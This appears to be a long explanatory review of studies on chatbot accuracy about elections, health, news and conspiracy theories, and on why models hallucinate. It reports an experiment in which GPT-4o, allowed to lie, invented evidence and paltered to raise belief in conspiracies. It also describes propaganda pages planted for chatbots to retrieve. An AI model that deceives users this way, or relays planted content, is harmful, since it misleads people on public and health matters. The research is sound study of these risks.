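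In some answers, the chatbots also told Scottish voters to bring ID. Voters need photo ID for UK general elections but not for Scottish Parliament elections, so the chatbots most likely applied the general election rule to the wrong election. Full Fact found the same kind of mistake in answers to its own questions about UK rules.

The 34.1% is an average over an unusual mix of five services, including Replika, a companion app for conversation and emotional support that few people would use to look up a polling date. Demos found that reliability varied significantly between the five, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The testing also took place on a single day, so it can't show whether the errors were lasting or temporary.

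### Where a third of the answers contain an error

Forum AI, a startup co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, found a similar error rate in the United States. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the startup asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The fuller version of the story, The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, gives a rate of nearly 52% for Grok. If all four chatbots got the same election questions, the other three averaged about 31%.

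Forum AI also reported the most widely repeated figure, that election answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, shortens this to "wrong 90% of the time" in its subtitle, though it explains in its first paragraph that the figure includes partisan lean and citations of foreign state media. An answer that cites Russia's RT uses a poor source, but the information it takes from RT may be true.

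Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics. The longer an answer is, the more chances an automatic grader has to flag an error that isn't there. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims, it will mark about 26% of answers that make 15 claims, all true, as containing an error. Forum AI's grader may be much better than that, but outsiders need the answers and the grades to find out. In response to the study, Anthropic said it would "welcome the opportunity to review the underlying data", and the other three companies did not comment.

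The IFPG audit is the best reason to doubt that a third of election answers are wrong. It found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions, including those on candidates' policies, backgrounds and controversies. With misleading claims included, the total is 10.9%. Both IFPG and Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and leaving Grok out of Forum AI's average closes little of the gap between their error rates. IFPG counted only clear errors, used everyday search phrases and collected its sample five months later. Any of these differences could explain a good part of the gap.

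### Conspiracy theories and propaganda

ISD's researchers also wrote five leading questions for each state, based on false or misleading claims about topics like non-citizen voting and hacked voting machines. These questions are contested because a large part of the American public believes some of the claims. In English, the chatbots refuted the claim in 91% of answers and endorsed it in 1% (four out of 300). Most of the rest took no clear position. The Spanish results were nearly the same.

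On this evidence, chatbots are more reliable about whether an election was stolen than about the deadline for fixing a signature. Journalists, courts and officials have written at length about the stolen-election claims, whereas a new deadline may appear on only a few official pages while many older pages still give the old one. The chatbots did worse on less clear-cut claims. Only Grok refuted a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting and returning other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the good results may not extend to new or very local rumours.

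The 1% figure is also uncertain because an AI model graded the answers and analysts checked only one in twenty. They judged the grader to be between 92% and 100% accurate. At 92% accuracy, it would have misjudged 24 of the 300 English answers, and it marked only 4 as endorsing a false claim. Even with that many mistakes, the finding that chatbots usually refute these claims would hold, but the exact rate of endorsement would be unreliable.

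Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, pressed the chatbots harder by posing as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories and repeatedly questioning the answers. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that every chatbot disputed every theory, even after repeated challenges. Norden had expected them to give in, since other studies had found that chatbots tend to agree with a persistent user eventually.

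Yet one in three of those answers contained a factual error, and half had an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Many of the broken links led to pages that federal agencies had taken down, so some of the bad citations were not entirely due to the chatbots.

ISD's 1% and the Brennan Center's one in three can both be right because they measure different errors. The Brennan Center counted errors anywhere in the answer. ISD's grader, like NewsGuard's analysts, judged whether the chatbot accepted the false claim in the question. It also noted other possible inaccuracies, but the researchers did not check them.

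The argument's first premise, that models often make factual errors on contested questions, holds only with qualifications. Chatbots seldom get the disputed claim itself wrong when fact checkers have covered the dispute well. They may still make mistakes in the supporting detail, and Norden worries that some of these will undermine the correct answer.

NPR's test of foreign propaganda used more recent claims, and chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false narratives. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and every chatbot pointed out that the premise was false. The claim was only weeks old, so chatbots can reject a recent falsehood if good reporting on it already exists.

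A chatbot that is good at rejecting false claims may still be poor at practical facts, and a single accuracy score would hide the difference. Claude repeated the fewest false claims of any chatbot in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, but made the most errors about voting in IFPG's October 2026 audit. The Claude model had changed between the two tests, but ISD found a similar mismatch between products tested in the same month. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second on practical questions, with 84% of its English answers accurate and complete, but gave an ambiguous reply to 18% of the false claims. Grok 4.3 scored only 66% on the practical questions but was ambiguous on no more than 4% of the claims.

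### News and images

Judging by the EBU's results, general news is harder for chatbots than voting rules. Journalists in 18 countries found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers to ordinary news questions. They did this in 2025, when only one of the election audits covered here, States United's first round, had begun. The journalists counted only serious errors, so Forum AI's standard would probably have given a higher error rate.

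Chatbots have particular trouble with videos and pictures. During Iran's missile attacks on Israel, Full Fact asked chatbots about a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in October 2024, and named a street and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly first posted the clip. A Gemini model also dated it to October 2024. Because the wrong answers partly agreed, a user who checked one chatbot against another could have become more confident in a falsehood.

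Brennan Center researchers showed chatbots AI-generated election images made to support conspiracy theories. The chatbots often called the images real, including ones they had generated themselves, and some chatbots credited them to actual photographers. The same chatbots had disputed every conspiracy theory put to them in words, so they may be more likely to accept a false claim when it is presented as a photograph.

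Neither organisation has published an error rate for images that is comparable to the figures for text. Any such rate for breaking news would depend on when the test was run. Several models corrected their answers after Full Fact published its fact checks, so a rate measured a week later is weak evidence of what the first people to ask were told.

### How current the figures are

Most of these results are for products that have since changed. The table gives the date of each test, or the publication date if the test date is unknown.

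| Audit | Date | Chatbots or models | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Tested from May 2025 | Free ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 20% (significant accuracy problems only) |
| States United, first round | Tested September–October 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United, second round | Tested January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 0% |
| Demos | Tested before the 2026 Scottish election | ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews, Grok, Replika | 34.1% |
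| Forum AI, in The Star | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Nearly 36% (elections) |
| ISD, in de la Fuente and colleagues | Tested June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish (voting rules) |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix | Published August 2026 | ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity's Sonar | About 33% |
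| IFPG, in Gardner | Tested October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews, AI Mode | 13.9% (voting rules), 5.1% (all questions) |
| Washington Post, in Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, AI Mode, Alexa+ | 22% (of districts named) |
| Princeton, in Bode and Groome | Presented shortly before the midterms | Chatbots and AI Overviews | About 5–8% (voting rules) |

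Recently published studies may test older models. The Brennan Center study by Bode and Groome came out in August 2026, but its chatbots included ChatGPT-4o, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. ISD's models were current in June, and several of their developers have since released newer ones. IFPG's October sample is the best available guide to what voters encountered just before the midterms, but it lists products rather than model versions, so its error rates can't be attributed to particular models released that autumn.

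Comparing rows of the table is a poor way to find a trend, because the questions and the graders changed along with the models. Two of the organisations ran their tests more than once, and both found improvement. In the BBC's part of the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% on a like-for-like comparison with the BBC's earlier research. Those issues include poor sourcing and missing context as well as false statements.

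The fall in the error rate States United measured, from 7% or 8% to zero, is less dramatic than it looks. The first round covered six states and the second only three. Partway through the second round, Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only a list of links. All 79 answers that the researchers collected through one of their Google accounts were such lists, which make no claims that could be false, so at most 323 of the 402 answers in that round contained prose. If the true error rate were 1%, 300 prose answers would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

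OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to reduce these errors by giving their chatbots better election data. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces that ChatGPT now uses data from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials. Anthropic has a similar partnership. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that their June results may not fully reflect either arrangement. Schaul and Duncan found significant errors in both companies' chatbots despite these partnerships, though mostly about districts and candidates rather than the voting rules that Democracy Works covers.

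ISD also reached five of its six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps. Meta raised a similar objection when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on an earlier test run the same way. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use Llama 2, a model for developers, to ask about elections. Proof News replied, in effect, that voters use such models without knowing it, in apps and websites that other companies build on them. The objection to ISD's figures is reasonable but limited, because the researchers switched on web search and used each company's default free model, and Muse Spark, the only model they tested through its consumer chatbot, had the lowest score in English.

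### Compared with searching the web

The sources people usually turn to instead of a chatbot also contain errors. Search engines did worse than the chatbots in NPR's propaganda test, but NPR counted what appeared on the screen, and searchers can skip a dubious link or open a second one.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that using conversational AI to look into political questions raised people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. The institute concludes that fears about the effect of chatbots on elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", and that AI models do not yet appear to be driving belief in misinformation.

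This is compatible with an error rate of one answer in ten, or even one in three. If most of what a chatbot tells people is true and some of it is new to them, they can end up better informed overall while picking up a few false beliefs. Searching has the same mixed effect.

The institute notes that its study was limited to one country, one election, a handful of models and short sessions. The study also compared chatbots with search on general political knowledge, so it doesn't show which is safer for an Arizona voter who needs a particular deadline. For that, the state's election website would be better than either.

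## Measured error rates on health and disputed science

Published figures on health and disputed science vary even more than those on elections. In an audit published in the medical journal BMJ Open in April 2026, experts rated half of the chatbots' answers problematic. In a 2024 experiment, a model argued with people who believed conspiracy theories, and a professional fact-checker who examined a sample of its claims found none that were false.

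### The BMJ Open audit

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all areas where misinformation is common. The questions included "Does 5G cause cancer?", "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" and "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?" (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*). Half the questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open-ended. Two experts in each area rated the answers.

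BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts checked the answers for accuracy, completeness and false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a summary from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

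This total, like the EBU's 45%, is not an error rate, because a true answer could count as problematic if it left out a warning.

Results varied a lot by area. Stuff, a South African technology site, reports that about a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic. Since half of all the answers were problematic, roughly two-thirds of those in the other three areas must have been. Nutrition was the worst, followed by athletic performance and stem cells.

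The chatbots differed less. Grok had the highest share of problematic answers at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%, which leaves an average of 44% for Gemini and DeepSeek. The overall differences in quality were not statistically significant, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict. BMJ Group reports that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, which is almost certainly a mistake. Grok would then account for 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and a gap that large between it and the other four chatbots would easily be significant.

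Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Based on the counts in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026), 59% of the open-ended answers and 40% of the closed ones were problematic to some degree. An open-ended question like "Which supplements are best for overall health?" calls for a list of recommendations, and one bad recommendation may be enough to make the whole answer problematic.

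The researchers also asked for ten scientific references with each answer to a closed question. The median completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. Some references had the wrong authors or broken links. Others cited papers that don't exist, which is a factual error even when the advice is sound.

Refusals hardly affect these figures, because the chatbots declined only two questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments. But the researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, which they acknowledge may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

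### Newer models

The answers were 14 months old when the audit came out. Hedrih lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022. Later tests used different questions and standards, so they can't show how much the 50% figure has changed, but they give some idea of how newer models perform on similar topics.

Chatbots do well on questions about vaccines. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots in March 2026 on 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish. Gemini 3 got 98% right, DeepSeek-V3.2 97%, Copilot 92% and ChatGPT-5.3 86%, for a combined error rate of 7%. ChatGPT and Copilot, which ran on the same OpenAI model, both missed a question about whether the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes long-term harm. All four chose the wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine. The researchers also asked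 two open questions and judged the answers correct but short on detail, though they had told the chatbots to use no more than 200 words.

The models did even better on familiar myths. In July 2025, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 myths from a list by Germany's public health institute. They asked about each myth neutrally, then asked again, this time claiming that experts agreed with the myth and requesting evidence for it. Two medical experts agreed that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The researchers work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines. They note that they tested only short, well-known myths and single exchanges.

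The most informative figures on other health questions come from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 comparison using patients' questions about respiratory problems. Each model gave 150 answers. ChatGPT-5.5 made a major factual error in 2.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5.3% and Grok 4.1 in 7.3%. But 35% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Grok's fell short of the top score for accuracy. An auditor who counted all of those as failures could therefore report a rate close to the BMJ Open figure, even though major errors were rare.

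Questions about wrist injuries, like most respiratory questions, are not contested. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) reports that 8 of 44 chatbot answers about wrist injuries contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of these answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The 18% average is imprecise because each chatbot gave only 11 answers. The reviewers found no potentially harmful advice.

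*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, published in August 2026, covers 290 answers to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. Its reviewers found potentially harmful content in answers from all five chatbots.

Language models also still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) found that, in answers about the skin condition rosacea, the share of made-up references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it had fewer chances to invent any.

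### Arguing against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The model used evidence to respond to each person's reasons for believing the theory. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

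Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 of the model's claims, because their result would be troubling if the model had persuaded people with invented facts. The fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. This is a very good result, but it is measured per claim, so a conversation with dozens of claims could still contain a falsehood.

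Most of the persuasive effect also seems to come from the facts. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), the effect persisted when the researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

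In January 2026, several of the same researchers published *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, they used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to lie and invent evidence. In the second, they gave the standard model the same instructions. In the third, they told it to make only accurate and truthful arguments. Perplexity's Sonar, an AI model connected to a search engine, scored the accuracy of 95,705 statements from 0 to 100.

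| GPT-4o version and instructions | Belief change, arguing against | Average accuracy, arguing against | Belief change, arguing for | Average accuracy, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | −12.1 | 79 | +13.7 | 70 |
| Standard model, lying allowed | −12.9 | 89 | +11.9 | 77 |
| Standard model, truthful arguments only | −11.2 | 91 | +4.8 | 90 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to make false claims, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o cited supposed classified documents and laboratory findings.

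Instructing the model to be truthful cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half and left debunking about as effective as before. The effect fell partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it started out in favour, then presented accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 14 points in these conversations.

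The truthful version still raised belief by almost five points. It could select suggestive facts or leave out context, a practice known as paltering. In the first two experiments, too, most of what the model said in favour of the theories was accurate. Among the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, the standard model with permission to lie still raised belief by almost ten points. A fact-checker could approve every sentence in such a conversation and miss that its conclusion was false.

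In the first experiment, participants trusted AI more after it misled them. Trust rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against. The researchers measured trust before revealing the deception. They then had the AI correct the false claims in a second conversation, which lowered belief to about six points below its starting level.

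The accuracy scores are averages, so a score of 89 does not mean that 89% of the claims were true. They are also only as reliable as the grader, although Costello and colleagues cite evidence that Sonar's ratings agree well with those of human fact-checkers. This weakness matters less for comparing instructions, because the same grader scored every version.

### Why the results differ

The debunking model, GPT-4 Turbo, did much better than the chatbots in the BMJ Open audit. Better technology can't explain the difference, because GPT-4 Turbo is older than four of the five audited models.

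The subjects are a more likely explanation, because writers have been rebutting theories about the Kennedy assassination for decades and a model can draw on that work. A review that Costello and colleagues quote found little sign of ChatGPT making things up, "at least when discussing high-profile and heavily discussed scientific issues".

Accuracy on health questions also varies by topic. *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4.0 and Gemini Advanced answered 94.7% of 38 questions about vaccine myths appropriately. It also cites a study on preventing rabies, a more specialised topic, in which 47.7% of ChatGPT's answers agreed fully with the researchers' standard. In sports nutrition, models generally do better on hydration and protein timing than on vitamin and mineral supplements, according to the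 2026 review *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*.

Nutrition poses a further difficulty because good evidence is scarcer. A model that gives a firm answer about a supplement may be presenting an unsettled question as settled. Experts may also disagree more when they rate the answer.

Leading questions probably explain less of the gap than the audit's design suggests. The loaded prompts that Reis and colleagues used did not get any of three models to endorse a vaccine myth, and the people in the 2024 experiment believed the theories they were discussing. Leading wording is likely to cause more errors when nobody has written a rebuttal. Stuff describes a study in which chatbots repeated and elaborated on medical terms that the researchers had made up and put in their prompts, so no website could have identified the terms as fake.

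The graders also used different criteria. Suppose someone asks which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer, and a chatbot lists five real clinics and accurately describes what they offer. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately might find nothing false, but the BMJ Open experts would have good reason to call the answer highly problematic, because it implies that the treatments work and could lead a patient to delay effective care.

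The instructions given to the model may matter just as much. In the debunking experiments, the researchers told the model to argue for the side the evidence supported. A chatbot asked about the carnivore diet has to work out the answer as well as defend it. An experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), falls between these cases. Its researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence, but let the model decide what the consensus was.

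A model that argues for the right conclusion can still make inaccurate claims. When GPT-4o ran without safeguards and was allowed to lie, 10% of its claims against conspiracy theories scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy. False claims therefore helped move some participants closer to the truth.

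## Why models err on contested questions

When a chatbot gets a recent event wrong, it is usually because its search did not find the right page. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on each day's news for two weeks in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from the articles of each of six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The questions had five options each and asked for details such as a date, a place or an exact figure. All six chatbots were given the questions at the same time, with web search switched on, which produced 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

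Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, scored 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 means little. OpenAI had released a newer model than GPT-5, GPT-5.2, two months earlier.

These scores depend heavily on search. Without it, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still got 51% to 61% right using inference and what they already knew, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing.

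### Answers from the wrong page

Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same topic that gave different details. It overrode what it had found with its own reasoning in 8.2% and misread a correct source in only 3.3%. All three models agreed on only about half the errors, so these shares are approximate.

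A further 9.2% were formatting failures. For example, GPT-5 explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, then submitted the answer letter for the Ministry of External Affairs.

The answers based on a different page are the most relevant to contested questions, because many of them look well founded. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10%, based on an industry website, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. The BBC had also reported that a Canadian television show cost less than C$5 million an episode, or US$3.6 million. Claude found both numbers but answered C$3.6 million, apparently treating the US dollar figure as Canadian.

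Some of these errors may not be errors, since the test scored answers against the BBC's article. The BBC wrote that *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok calculated an average of 4.95 million from figures for each season and was marked wrong for choosing five million. The BBC put the audience for the Super Bowl half-time show at 125 million, and Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million. Gemini's answer also cited measurements of 124.9 million for the game and 128.2 million for the show, which would make both the BBC's figure and Gemini's choice wrong. When reputable sources disagree, a good answer names its source or gives the range, but a multiple-choice test can't give credit for either.

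Figures that change as an event develops cause similar errors. After floods in Morocco, BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from one city. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, probably from earlier in the flood. Because 50,000 was not among the answer options, it chose 10,000. A user asking the same question in a chat would probably have been given the old count as if it were current.

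### Hindi and open answers

Every model did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five languages. Weak models widened the gap, but even the five strongest had an error rate of about 16% in Hindi, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages, according to Stanford HAI.

The models wrote fluent Hindi, and the researchers attribute most of the gap to search. Answers to Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet or other website. An English page on the same subject often gives a different number or quotes a different person. Two other things probably added to the gap. The researchers sent every question from US servers, which may have favoured English results. BBC Hindi also carries more local, transport and education news, on which the models did worse in every language.

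Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions with and without the multiple-choice options to see how much the format helped. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which AI model graded the answers. The drop was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The graders also marked replies like "I could not find..." as incorrect, so the 29% or 30% of open answers marked wrong include abstentions as well as factual errors.

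### A false detail in the question

People asking about the news often misremember a detail. The researchers imitated this by changing one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news. They added a sixth option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer", which was the correct answer.

One altered question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 gave the son's correct birth name but did not mention that the son was alive, so its answer confirmed the false premise.

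The four models in this test scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions. The table shows how they did on the altered ones.

| Model | Pointed out the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The two columns differ because the researchers scored them separately. A model got credit for detection if it flagged or corrected the false detail in its reasoning. It got credit for accuracy only if it then chose the sixth option. Claude must have flagged the problem but chosen another option in at least 32 of the 100 questions. The researchers call this a failure of recovery, in which the model notices that something is wrong but doesn't reach the correct answer.

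Some answers marked wrong may still have been helpful. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53% but attributed it to another group, the Center for Progressive Reform. The test would have marked a chatbot wrong for correcting the attribution and then choosing 53%, even though that answer would have given the user both the reported figure and its source.

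Grok showed the opposite pattern, choosing the right option in at least 11 questions without pointing out the false premise. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to its search, which often found the true facts anyway. Grok may also have picked the remaining option because it found no support for any of the first five. In either case, the user would not learn what was wrong with the question.

The fall from 88–96% to 19–70% therefore overstates how often a reader would be misled. A better measure is the share of answers that never challenged the false detail, which was still high, at 20% for Gemini, 22% for Claude, 41% for Grok and 64% for GPT-5. Chatbots did much better on the election falsehoods in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, but most of those were familiar, whereas the Stanford researchers had just made theirs up, so nobody had published corrections. The researchers suggest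 that the models accepted the user's version of events and then looked for material to fit it. They also caution that they wrote the questions to mislead, so the results do not measure how often ordinary users' mistakes cause errors.

### Pages planted for chatbots to find

Some people publish false pages so that chatbots will use them. The "flock of sheep" remark falsely attributed to Moldova's Igor Grosu came from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. The Decoder traces it to the Pravda network, which publishes in bulk on roughly 150 websites so that AI systems will pick up the content.

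The method exploits how search works. When asked whether Grosu made the remark, a chatbot searches for his name and the phrase. News outlets seldom report that a politician did not say something, so until a fact-checker writes about the story, most of the matching pages may repeat it. A model that summarises those pages accurately gives a false answer. Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity all gave false answers about the remark in August 2025, and Perplexity cited social media posts as evidence. Claude gave only three false answers in that month's test, so this story accounted for at least a third of them.

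Blocking known propaganda sites helps only up to a point. Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites in March 2025, but then began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. NewsGuard also found chatbots confusing long-established newspapers with propaganda sites with similar names.

Some reliable publishers try to keep chatbots out. The BBC restricts automated access and has threatened legal action against AI companies that copy its articles without permission. In the Stanford audit, Claude and the two OpenAI models each cited the BBC in at most 0.2% of answers, while Grok cited it in 28.5%. Propagandists have no reason to block chatbots, so the pages a chatbot can read may be less reliable than those a person can open in a browser. But the effect in this audit was limited. Claude got 90% of the questions right without ever citing the BBC, so other sites usually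 had the facts.

How often planted pages cause errors is disputed. If the pattern in the small Harvard Kennedy School study holds generally, planting pages works mainly on topics where little else has been written, and a few good articles can counter it.

### Rewards for guessing

Models also make false statements when nobody has misled them. Kalai and colleagues trace this to pretraining and to how developers score their models.

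Their argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training data with an equal number of random, plausible falsehoods, and a program has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement and can label the more probable ones as true. The researchers prove that a model's rate of false output is tied to how often it gets these labels wrong:

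error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays, V/E is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures a simple kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. If a fact follows no pattern and is absent from the training data, labelling statements about it as valid or false is close to random guessing, so the mislabelling rate approaches one half and the error rate approaches one.

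This holds even if every statement in the training data is true. A related result gives a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The minimum is the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely miss a country's capital, which appears thousands of times in the data.

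Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

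One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, then guessing at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. Guessing breaks even at 75% confidence.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the work, published in Nature. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, so it would have ranked first on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

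Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all made fewer errors when each model answered a question twice and abstained if it found the two answers inconsistent. All four also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who judged this remedy by accuracy alone would reject it.

### Objections to the guessing explanation

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a direct reply to OpenAI's argument, holds that better scoring can't fix the problem because a language model represents patterns in text rather than facts about the world and can't detect when it lacks grounds for a statement. On this view, a model could learn to produce the words "I don't know" but not when to use them.

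The experiment with repeated answers counts against the strong form of this objection, that models have no usable sign of their own ignorance, because abstaining when two answers disagreed consistently removed errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers trained models with a reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But the main evidence comes from maths problems, which have checkable answers, and most contested questions are harder to score.

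Another objection is that some errors are unavoidable in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid all falsehoods by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims can be true because the proof concerns a model that has to answer everything.

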